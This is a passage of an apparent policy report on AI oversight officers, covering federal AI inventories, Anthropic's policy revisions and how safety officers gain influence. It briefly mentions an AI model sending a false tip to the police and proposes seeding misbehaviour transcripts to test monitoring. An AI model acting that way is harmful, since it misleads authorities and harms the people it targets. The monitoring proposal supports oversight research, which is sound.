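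Lauren Edelman extended this idea to the law in 1992, using a survey of 346 American organisations to study how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The law banned discrimination, but it was weakly enforced and left employers much room to decide what compliance involved. Many employers set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which showed good faith without necessarily changing whom they hired. Over time, these measures helped define what people understood compliance to mean. Edelman thought they could still have real effects, since staff hired partly for show may take the job seriously and push for change.

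The federal rules on AI also meet the conditions she described. They set out procedures, use vague terms such as "principal basis", and leave agencies to judge themselves. Both careful oversight and symbolic compliance can produce extensive paperwork, so the theory is hard to test without evidence about decisions.

### Chief data officers

The closest precedent for the federal chief AI officer is the chief data officer (CDO), who is responsible for how an agency manages and uses data. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, required each of the 24 largest agencies to name a CDO, and it set up a council for them. It also required agencies to make their data open by default and to publish a full inventory of it, including descriptions of data they cannot release.

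The law dates from January 2019, but the budget office did not issue its main guidance on the open-data provisions until January 2025. The inventories were due on 30 September 2026, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026). A month before the deadline, the officers' council published a 78-page compliance guide for agencies. The council's chair, Kirsten Dalboe, expected few agencies to finish on time and recommended working in phases.

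The Data Foundation has surveyed the officers every year since 2020, but the samples are tiny. *Enabling Mission Success* (O'Toole, 2023) reports that 13.4% of the 201 data officials invited responded, or about 27 people. Only 19% of the 2022 respondents answered again. About 23 people answered in 2025. Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) reports 189 respondents, but that is probably the number invited, which would make the response rate about 12%.

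| Share of officers who | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt very or completely successful in their mission | 55% | 46% | 37–40% | 43% | 61% |
| Found their responsibilities very or completely clear | – | 52% | 33% | Lower again | – |
| Had five or fewer staff | – | – | 48% (fewer than five) | 36–40% | 48–57% |
| Found the officers' council very or completely helpful | – | – | 19% | 47% | 56–57% |

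The ranges reflect disagreements between accounts of the same surveys. For example, *Navigating Transition and Change* (Darris, 2026) reports that 57% of respondents had five or fewer staff in 2025, while *New Federal CDO Survey Reveals How Data Leaders are Navigating a Year* (Data Foundation, 2026) reports 48%. With 23 respondents, that is a difference of two people. The 61% who felt successful would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample.

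Several findings are consistent with compliance drift. Clarity about the role fell, and by 2024 almost half of the officers cited conflicting legal authorities, according to Deloitte's *The 2024 Survey of Federal Chief Data Officers*. In 2025, about 40% of officers lost six or more employees. An office under pressure can let its work with the public lapse without missing a deadline. Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* reports that the share of officers who dealt with the general public at least monthly fell from 40% to 28%, although a central aim of the law was to make data more useful to the public.

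But each of these findings has another explanation. The 2023 sample included more officers from lower levels of government, who had more reason to find the role unclear because the law did not create their posts. The fall in team size may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good 2024. Nick Hart of the foundation told Nextgov that five employees may still be more than many of these offices had in their early years.

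Other findings contradict the drift account. Officers felt more successful in 2025 than in any of the four previous years, and in 2024 they reported that their organisations had become better at using data. They found the council far more useful than before, and fewer named money as a need (67%, down from 88% in 2024). Because the guidance came late, the officers also went six years without a firm deadline for their largest document, so it is hard to argue that this document crowded out their other work.

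The rise in reported success is weaker evidence against drift than it seems. An officer who now sees the job as completing an inventory can truthfully report more success than one still trying to change how the agency makes decisions. The surveys would be more informative if officers had to name a decision their work had changed. An inventory is also useful, since an agency cannot protect data it doesn't know it has.

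The surveys show that the data officer post survived confusion and staff cuts, but not whether it drifted. Whether it did matters for AI oversight partly because 30% of the data officers who responded in 2025 were also chief AI officers.

### Federal AI plans and inventories

Chief AI officers have had more and earlier deadlines than the data officers had. Their agencies had to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due.

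Some plans looked like form-filling. The Energy Department described its problems with data and computer systems in almost the same words as the year before, and parts of the General Services Administration and Veterans Affairs plans had also barely changed. That could be drift, or the problems could have stayed the same. But Homeland Security had written the risk management framework it promised in 2024, and the Energy Department had set up a group to help decide which systems were high-impact.

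Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventories contain 3,611 entries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105% from 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, evidently because it used a higher count for 2024. Neither figure is a good measure of growth in the government's AI use. For example, NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency began to include research projects.

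How agencies labeled the entries matters more than the total number. Agencies labeled about 12% of them high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the equivalent categories in 2024. They listed another 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that officials decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, and neither was in operation. None of the four uses it had treated as risky in 2024 kept such a label, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. One of the four helped staff deal with a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 the tool was supposed to recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting information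 and checking that forms are complete. The lower label is reasonable, and may even show that the rules worked, if the department removed the ranking function, but it is symbolic compliance if the department changed only the description.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, encouraged other agencies to read the rules narrowly. It advised them that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer as saying that "overly cautious" agencies had been applying the safeguards to any use of AI in hiring. That complaint is fair if agencies were testing software that drafts job advertisements as though it chose the candidates. But Quinn Anex-Ries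 of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can heavily influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards.

OPM's argument depends on officials having time to review recommendations independently. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October that staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable." An official who approves 100 recommendations in an afternoon is not reviewing them independently, but the agency's inventory entry would look the same as if they were. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether a system is part of the decision-making process. That test would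 leave less room for interpretation, but it would also cover many more systems.

### The deadline of April 2026

The best test of the rules was whether agencies would switch off systems that did not comply, a step they had already put off once. Of the 227 risky uses agencies reported in the 2024 inventory, 206 received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration's memo then set a new deadline of 3 April 2026.

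For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table below combines its findings with counts of high-impact systems from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

| Position shortly after the deadline | High-impact systems | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| The agency reported that it had complied | 91 | Veterans Affairs (90), Labor (1) |
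| Published entries showed unfinished or missing safeguards | 4 | State (2), NASA (1), Environmental Protection Agency (1) |
| The agency removed the high-impact label | 3 | Energy (2), Environmental Protection Agency (1) |
| The agency retired the system or moved it back to an earlier stage | 5 | Veterans Affairs (4), State (1) |
| The agency had published no update | 171 at all stages of development | Justice (114), Homeland Security (55), Health and Human Services (2) |

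These counts are incomplete. Labor and NASA also removed or paused systems that fell short, but did not say how many. The Transportation and Commerce departments published no update. The 171 systems in the last row include some that were not yet in use and so did not need all the safeguards. A completed entry also does not prove that an agency tested its system well.

FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The department may have filled in the form without checking whether it applied, or may have changed the label later. Agencies had exempted 110 uses by deciding that the rules didn't cover them, but had publicly reported almost no waivers for covered uses. Many of the 110 decisions may have been correct, but the pattern fits the incentive to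 relabel a system instead of seeking a waiver.

AI Analytics found much larger gaps. Of the 445 high-impact systems in the consolidated 2025 inventory, 45 were listed as having completed testing before deployment, 82 had testing in progress, and 318 had no information on testing. The inventory listed an established appeal process for only 16. But the consolidated file may leave out what agencies added in April, and Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the systems, later filled in the safeguard entries for the 90 it had deployed. A blank entry may mean that an agency skipped the work, did it without reporting it, or did not yet have to do it.

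Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. It filled in most of the missing safeguards, but some of its other changes are hard to explain. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection lowered the label of an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the entries about its safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, where the safeguards might not apply to it, although it had been in operation since September 2025. Its safeguard entries, all previously marked "in progress", also disappeared.

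The same update contains some of the best evidence against drift. ICE retired a tool for screening job applications and its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while they awaited a decision on their case. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one of its screening tools as high-impact. ICE did not say whether the rules had prompted either retirement, and an agency can also retire a tool because it doesn't work. But the deadline did force agencies to look at each system again.

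The deadline therefore had some effect, though much of the visible activity involved labels and missing entries. It is too early to say that chief AI officers have drifted, because nobody has a good record of what they changed before the paperwork grew. The inventories do show how they could drift, with officials putting their effort into deciding that a system needs no safeguards instead of making it safer.

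### Revisions to Anthropic's policy

Unlike an agency, a developer can rewrite the rules that its own safety officer enforces. Anthropic is the best-documented case, partly because it keeps its old policies online and explains its changes. In October 2024, a year after adopting its first Responsible Scaling Policy, it published a list of four ways it had fallen short of the policy, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk.

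| What the policy called for | What happened | What Anthropic did next |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at least every three months | The latest tests finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Staff used tasks they considered better, without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | Some lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts | Began to track such gaps |
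| A safety margin for models scaled up sixfold | The tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin | Amended the policy to reflect that it could not predict so far ahead with confidence |

The three-day delay is almost the opposite of drift. Anthropic says its staff used the time to get better performance out of the model, which made the test more informative. An office that cared mainly about paperwork would have finished a worse test on time. The third failure was more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic acknowledged the gap but thought the tests were unlikely to have greatly underestimated the models.

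Anthropic's response to the delay is harder to defend. It could have allowed a two-week grace period, but it doubled the interval between scheduled tests, which doubled how long a model's abilities could grow before the next one. Anthropic argued that a tight schedule produces rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible. The change was sensible if later tests included the techniques that earlier ones had missed, but otherwise it gave the company more time without improving the tests.

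The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Goals and regular Risk Reports replaced many of the conditions under which Anthropic would have had to stop. Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It kept some commitments that apply when it can be confident its competitors are taking equivalent precautions.

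Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

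Critics say that Anthropic's own employees led them to expect that the company would adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more but keep its promise to stop, which the critics considered the whole point of the policy. Some argue that a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes expensive was never a commitment. In their view, the officer used to enforce limits and now helps write reports explaining why the company may continue.

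The timing gives the critics some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, although it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have triggered further requirements. Despite this difficulty, the company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than an earlier one.

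GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes a position between the two sides. It favours honesty about constraints over retaining commitments that a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports and goals still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

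Some of the goals could become paperwork more easily than others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but a company can do both without making any model safer. Another goal is for the company's own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all participants in its public reward programme combined. That goal is much harder to meet through paperwork alone, because the outsiders' results provide a comparison.

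### Telling drift from sensible revision

AI changes fast, so the rules about it need frequent revision, and a loosened rule alone does not show drift. Several signs help to distinguish drift from needed revision.

| Sign | Suggests sensible revision | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The rule changes before anyone knows which system it will affect | The rule changes when a system is about to fail it |
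| Replacement | Something else can still stop or alter a decision | Only a report takes its place |
| Reasons | They are specific enough for later evidence to refute | There are none, or they only restate the new label |
| Record | The old version stays public | The old entries disappear |
| Direction | Some changes make the rules stricter | Nearly every change makes them looser |
| Effect | The officer can name decisions that changed | The officer can name only documents |

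Customs and Border Protection's treatment of its identity tool fails on reasons and record. Anthropic does well on both. It also passes the test on direction, because it added a new weapons threshold in March 2025 and gave its trustees more power over external reviews in April 2026. Anthropic's February rewrite looks worse on timing and replacement. Anthropic paused some training later in the year without a rule requiring it, which defenders of the rewrite can cite, but the pause followed a series of hacking incidents, and there is no public sign that a Risk Report prompted it.

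The officer's effect on decisions is the most informative sign and the hardest to observe. To measure it, an organisation could have each team write down its plans before the officer's review, then compare them with what the team does afterwards. If the officer changed one decision for every 15 documents, which is the break-even rate, the chance of 45 documents in a row changing nothing would be less than 5%. An officer whose last 45 documents changed nothing should probably write fewer, unless teams are fixing their systems beforehand because they know a review is coming.

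## Quick wins and dependence on allies

An officer who has produced only documents will find it hard to get staff or money. Advisers therefore often recommend a quick win, a small, visible early success that justifies a new post. They also tell new officers to make allies, because an officer owns few of the systems she is responsible for and has to persuade the owners of the rest. Chief data officers have followed this advice for longer than AI officers have.

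### Why advisers recommend quick wins

The first federal data officers used quick wins to avoid "becoming a mere compliance function", according to the Federal CDO Council's *The Progress and Promise of Federal Enterprise Analytics* (2023). They found projects that helped parts of an agency share data, while also working on data management rules, which take longer to produce results.

Managing data well is hard to get credit for, and it often involves asking people to change their habits, which they tend to resist. Stackpole's *8 ways chief data officers can demonstrate value* reports the advice of Thomas Davenport, a Babson College professor who has studied the chief data officer role for years. He tells companies new to this work to choose a few uses of data, such as improving a supply chain, and finish them. He also suggests getting the finance department to certify the results. A saving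 that finance has confirmed is harder to dismiss in a budget meeting than one the officer has calculated herself.

A good result can greatly improve an officer's standing. Craig Brabec ran data and analytics at McDonald's for less than two years, and in that time sales through digital channels rose 60% in the company's largest markets. It's unclear how much his team contributed to the increase, but few executives would question the need for an officer with that record.

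In DataIQ's *What CDOs wish they knew before taking the job*, an experienced officer tells newcomers to say yes as much as possible for the first six months. This may be good advice for a data officer, but it would be bad for a safety officer. If major models come out about every 110 days, she would face at least one release in that time, and colleagues who had seen her approve it without objection would expect the same next time.

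### How long data officers last

Quick wins are attractive partly because data officers seem to have little time in the post. In August 2021, Davenport, Randy Bean and Josh King wrote in the Harvard Business Review that the average chief data officer lasted only two and a half years. One reason they gave, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Average chief data officer tenure just 2.5 years*, is that many companies are unsure what they want from the role. Foundry, which hosted a discussion between the three, described the problem as a "mix of high expectations and low ability to deliver value quickly".

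Eastwood's *Chief data officers don't stay in their roles long. Here's why* reports that chief data officers have shorter tenures than chief executives, who stay nearly seven years, and chief financial and information officers, who stay just over four and a half. Davenport and Bean thought that a data officer had a honeymoon of about 18 months, after which superiors expected a major transformation. They thought an officer who had delivered one might leave for a new challenge, while one who hadn't would be under pressure to go. Eastwood adds that few get fired and many leave for better jobs.

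These averages may exaggerate turnover. If companies had created data officer posts at a steady rate over the past five years and nobody had left, the average officer would still have served only two and a half years. The post was spreading quickly when Davenport and his co-authors wrote, so its newness may explain some of the difference in tenure between data officers and chief executives. Chief AI officers' tenures will look short for the same reason, since the number of organisations in Schmitt's census that had such an officer grew ninefold between 2022 and August 2026.

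Later figures on tenure conflict. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Chief Data Officer Role* reports that in a 2025 survey 53.7% of data officers served less than three years and 24.1% less than two. DataIQ's *1.9 Years* gives an even lower average tenure for Europe, citing a report produced with Databricks, which sells data software. Deloitte calls the revolving door a myth. In its survey, 56% of data and analytics chiefs expected to retire in the role and only 9% planned to leave. According to Auto Remarketing's *Deloitte survey highlights growing impact of chief data and analytics officer*, the sample was 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. They were predicting their own futures, and officers who had already left could not take part. EY (2026) found signs of longer service but could not tell whether turnover had fallen or the result was a statistical effect.

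In an annual survey that has run under several names since 2012, large companies also say whether the post is working. The 2024 figures come from MIT Sloan's *4 ways for data officers to take the helm on AI initiatives*, and the 2026 figures from Data Privacy + Security Insider's *The State of AI* (2026).

| Survey year | Companies with a chief data officer | Respondents who rated the role a success |
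|---|---|---|
| 2022 (94 executives) | 74% | 40% |
| 2024 (more than 100 organisations) | 83% | 51% |
| 2025 | 84% | 48% |
| 2026 (nearly 110 companies) | 90% | Nearly 70% |

The rise in 2026 is probably too large to be due to chance, though the companies taking part may have changed, and the wording of the question seems to vary from year to year. Many respondents are data or technology executives, who have a reason to think well of the post. Still, the trend suggests that companies are getting used to having a data officer. They might get used to a newer kind of officer too after a decade or so.

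### What quick wins displace

Suppose a safety officer will stay in her job for 30 months, and her team needs 24 months to build a reliable system for reporting incidents. If the team works on nothing else, it will finish before she leaves, but she will have nothing to show when her honeymoon period ends at 18 months. If the team spends a third of its time on quick wins, the system will take 36 months, and she will leave before it is ready.

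Quick wins can still be worth it if they bring in more staff. If the company responds to them by enlarging the team by half at the end of the first year, the team will finish the system in month 28. If the new staff arrive after month 18, the officer will have left before it is finished. These dates assume that she puts the extra people on the slow work. She will be tempted to use them for more quick wins, because quick wins got her the extra staff.

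The Federal CDO Council's advice to do both kinds of work in parallel therefore suits large offices better than small ones. About half of the federal data officers who answered the Data Foundation's 2025 survey had five or fewer staff.

### Getting credit for an accident that didn't happen

Unlike a data officer's success, which is usually an event such as a rise in sales, a safety officer's main success is the absence of an incident that might not have happened even without the officer's work.

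A hypothetical company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. A good safety officer would halve that, while a bad one would make no difference. Over two and a half years, the chance of no accident is about 97.5% with the good officer and 95% with the bad one. If the officer's superiors start out thinking she is equally likely to be good or bad, two and a half years without an accident should raise their estimate that she is good from 50% to just under 51%. An accident should lower it to about a third. A single accident would therefore hurt her reputation much more than a whole term without one would help it.

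Ethics staff at technology companies have met the same problem. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes an intern whose team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw strong enough evidence of this. Without it, the company kept increasing engagement, the measure it cared about most.

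A safety officer needs results she can show before an accident. She could hide 20 transcripts of a model misbehaving among thousands of ordinary ones. If the company's monitoring finds eight of them in the first month and 16 three months later, everyone can see the improvement. This would also address a weakness, since Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the police. The table lists other possible quick wins.

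| Visible result | What it tells the company | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults that monitoring catches | Whether anyone would notice a real problem | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Ways around a safeguard that testers find and engineers close | Whether particular weaknesses have gone | Testers can raise the count by hunting for trivial flaws |
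| Time taken to shut a model down in a drill | Whether staff can act on a warning | Staff who expect the drill will be faster |
| Plans that teams changed after a review | Whether the officer affects decisions | The changes may be minor |

A fall in reported incidents is a poor quick win, because staff can cause it by reporting less. For the first year or two, a safety officer should probably hope for more reports. She should tell her superiors in advance that a rise is a good sign, because saying so afterwards will look like an excuse.

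Metrics can also cause problems. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* that most of the practitioners they interviewed considered the lack of suitable measures one of their biggest problems, but some thought misleading measures were a greater threat than having none. In Ali and colleagues' interviews, engineers who were given tools for checking fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody knew. If an officer makes up a threshold to get a quick win, teams may reach it and then stop working on the problem.

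### Sponsors and reporting lines

Jane Wiseman of Harvard's Kennedy School studied federal data officers in 2018, just before the law required large agencies to have one. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *How Can Agencies Make the Most of Their Data?* (2018) reports that only six of the 24 departments and major agencies then had one at the top level. Wiseman's *Data-Driven Government* uses interviews to profile five of these early officers. She had also interviewed every city data officer and some state ones, and MeriTalk reported that she told a conference no two in the country had the same job description.

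Because so little was in writing, much depended on who backed the officer. According to Federal News Network's summary, Wiseman concluded that the successful officers were those whom senior leaders had empowered to make decisions. She told StateScoop that in cities the mayor has to make the officer's mandate visible to all senior staff and step in when support is needed, especially to get other departments to share data. Private encouragement from the mayor helps much less, because the officer cannot cite it in a dispute with a department that has never heard it.

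Wiseman's cases give less clear evidence on reporting lines. Brandon Pustejovsky, the first data officer at the US Agency for International Development, reported to the chief information officer rather than the agency's head. He still built a team of 40, and Wiseman counted his agency among the federal leaders in using data to make decisions. But an officer quoted by DataIQ warns that anyone who reports to a chief information or operating officer will "always be fighting for attention".

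DataIQ's own figures seem to support the warning. Data officers with a place at board level lead offices of 265 people on average, compared with 54 where access is limited. But a company that cares about data may give its officer both a large staff and a place at board level, so the place may not be the reason for the larger staff. EY found that data officers who report to business executives describe their work as closer to creating value, while those who report to technology executives emphasise infrastructure. A safety officer under a head of research might likewise come to see her job as helping research go smoothly, without anyone telling her to.

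Wiseman chose officers who were doing well, so her study can't show how many others had an equally supportive boss and failed anyway. Her report was also meant to promote the post, and its publisher belongs to a company that sells data technology. The study is good evidence of how successful officers worked but weaker evidence of why they succeeded.

Safety officers often have less to offer colleagues than data officers do. A data officer who asks a department to share its records can often offer something in return, such as a better forecast. One of the officers Wiseman studied returned $5 for every $1 spent on staff. A safety officer often has to ask for a delay, more tests or a weaker product, and the benefit may go to people outside the company. Effective data officers know "when to push and when to back off", Wiseman told Government Technology. A safety officer needs this skill too,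 but she fails at her job if she backs off just before a dangerous release to save a friendship.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

People who worked on AI ethics at technology companies before most of today's safety posts existed had to rely on allies even more. Three interview studies describe their experience from the late 2010s to about 2022. The studies are dated and deal more with unfair treatment of users than with catastrophic risk, but no AI officer has left a fuller account of trying to change a product without the power to stop it.

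In the earliest study, published in 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd identified three beliefs in technology companies that conflict with ethics work. Ali and colleagues summarise these as technological solutionism (the idea that every problem has a technical fix), meritocracy and market fundamentalism. A new officer with many allies in the company could still find that they all share these beliefs.

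Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by investigating possible bias in models about to go into use. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found something, which is a quick win of a kind, though the volunteers bore the burden of achieving it. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020. The study does not give their reasons, but several had described the work as stressful.

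Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out. This works best for harms that would make a good news story. It is much harder to write a good story about a flaw that raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on or around responsible AI. They had approached more than 150, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most worried staff may be missing from the sample. Product teams were mostly friendly, but managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. One former engineer said that no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

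So the staff relied on winning people over. One found out who had the most influence in each product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This second approach is sensible when the safer product is also the better one, but several interviewees gave examples where the right answer was not to use AI at all, which is hard to present as an improvement to the AI.

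The most worrying finding for oversight is that ethics staff spent their effort on people who cared, and sometimes gave up entirely on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. Suppose an officer catches 80% of the serious problems in teams that welcome her and none in teams that avoid her. If half the problems are in teams that avoid her, she catches only 40% overall, even though everyone she deals with will tell her superiors that she is helpful. One director in the study had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that ethical issues rarely arose, although academics had repeatedly criticised algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias.

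Reorganisations made all this harder, because they broke up relationships that staff had spent months building. The intern looking for evidence of harm had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what earlier teams had learned, so he risked repeating their work. The problem persists. OpenAI, for example, has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams.

Relying on individuals also exposes them to personal risk. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if something went wrong and saw no protection for himself. Interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. Staff from these groups were often the most committed to the work, so a company that drives them out loses the people most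 likely to speak up.

Today's safety officers are more senior than most of these interviewees, and some have a formal say in releases, so they should depend less on being liked. But even an officer who can veto a release relies on friendly engineers to tell her where to look, and teams that don't like her will tell her less.

### The chief privacy officers

The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful about corporate privacy, finding that internal ties gave privacy officers real influence when there was also outside pressure. Rakova and colleagues describe three internal parts to those findings. Privacy has to get onto the board's agenda, so that it receives attention and money. A professional who works across departments has to lead the effort. And the business units need their own expertise, so that privacy becomes part of how they manage their work.

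Bamberger and Mulligan's more surprising finding is that an external factor, vague law, could strengthen privacy officers. When a company could not tell exactly what privacy required, it had to rely on its own experts' judgement, which gave them autonomy and power. With a precise list of requirements, managers could have ticked off the items without asking anyone.

This seems to contradict Edelman's work on civil rights law, in which vague rules let employers get by with symbolic measures. Enforcement may explain the difference. An executive who fears an unpredictable penalty needs someone to tell her what is safe, while one who expects no penalty only needs someone to write the policy. If so, vague rules help an officer when executives expect to be penalized for breaking them, and otherwise mostly help people who want to ignore the officer.

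Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines, but many also wanted clear standards so that staff did not have to settle difficult questions by themselves. Legal uncertainty benefits an expert whom the board already consults, but a junior employee arguing with a product manager would much rather have a rule to point to.

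For AI, the outside pressure varies. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against the makers of the largest models, and many of the Code's terms leave room for judgement. These conditions are close to those Bamberger and Mulligan described. The White House Accord is also vague, but no regulator enforces it, so it gives a safety officer's allies little reason to support her when doing so becomes expensive. Federal chief AI officers are in an even weaker position, because the White House office that checks their compliance is also pressing them to speed up.

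Officers also need power inside the company, which outside pressure can't replace. Jules Polonetsky, who was chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and AOL in the early 2000s, told Axios that chief AI officers should learn from the experience of chief privacy officers. He said such roles "can just be for show" without proper tools, staff and authority.

### When the sponsor leaves

An officer who depends on one powerful sponsor can lose her influence if either of them leaves. If data officers stay for an average of two and a half years and chief executives for seven, and each person's chance of leaving stays the same from month to month, the pair will last about 22 months on average. A reorganisation could separate them sooner.

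According to DataIQ, when a data officer leaves, the successor tends to change the agenda, restructure the team and spend months winning back a mandate, and business units that have heard the promises before stop listening. A new sponsor can do similar damage even if the officer stays, because the quick wins that impressed the old sponsor carry little weight with the new one.

The measures that last are those that work without goodwill, such as a form that managers have to fill in even if they have never met the safety officer. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that their companies had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of each product's development and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. Most of them liked this. They doubted that a checklist would fix anything by itself, but it brought products to experts' attention, including products from teams that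 would never have asked for help.

Expertise inside the product teams can also survive an executive's departure, as can software that blocks unsafe actions by default. Davenport similarly recommends building guardrails into data systems so that people do the right thing without persuasion. A budget line is less secure, because the next executive can cut it without explaining why. Written rules can be removed too, as the White House memos and Anthropic's policy show, but whoever removes one usually has to do so openly. An informal understanding between two executives ends when one of them leaves.

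An officer can use a quick win to ask for authority that depends less on her current allies. Suppose her team finds a serious flaw a week before a launch, the engineers fix it, and a grateful chief executive asks the officer what she needs. She could ask for two more staff, or for a standing rule that she sees the raw test results of every model before anyone sets its release date. The staff would help immediately, but she will need the rule more under the next chief executive, who may not remember the flaw.

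## Whether such officers change outcomes

Allies, budgets and standing rules are worth winning only if officers make their organisations' AI less harmful, or at least improve decisions about it.

### What would count as success

The most direct measure is how many people an organisation's AI hurts, and how badly. But serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about an officer, so it helps to look at the officer's decisions too. Suppose an agency wants to launch 100 systems, of which ten are dangerous. An officer who blocks eight of the dangerous systems and five safe ones is doing a good job. One who blocks nine dangerous systems and 60 safe ones prevents slightly more harm, but deprives the agency of two-thirds of the systems it could safely use.

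Few organisations know these numbers, so they tend to count titles, staff and documents. Banking shows that a title can mean little. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US banking groups. Only 40% of them had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them had one by 2008, when the banking system nearly collapsed.

Staff numbers can mislead because organisations that take more risk have more reason to hire people to watch it. The same study found stronger risk management at banks with smaller capital buffers and larger derivatives trading operations. A developer with a large safety team may likewise have the most dangerous models. Counting documents is no better, since an officer can write many without changing a decision.

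### Banks with stronger risk officers

The best data on whether risk officers make a difference come from banks. Ellul (2015) notes in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that failures of governance and risk management are among the most commonly cited causes of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Some banks came through the crisis much better than others, so researchers could examine whether those banks had more powerful risk officers.

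Ellul and Yerramilli measured that power with an index. They read the annual reports and shareholder filings of their 72 banks, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets, and recorded six things for each year from 1994 to 2009.

| Part of the index | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has an officer in charge of risk across the whole company | 81% of cases |
| That officer is an executive officer | 40% |
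| The officer is one of the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average bank's | 44% |

A statistical technique called principal component analysis then combined the six measures into one score, giving more weight to those that tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves. The pay measure is partly guesswork, because companies have to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

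The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This was 4.7% for the average bank. The table shows how outcomes differed for a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average bank and one in the top sixth.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Tail risk in 2007–2008 | 11% lower |
| Annual share return in 2007–2008 | 42% higher |
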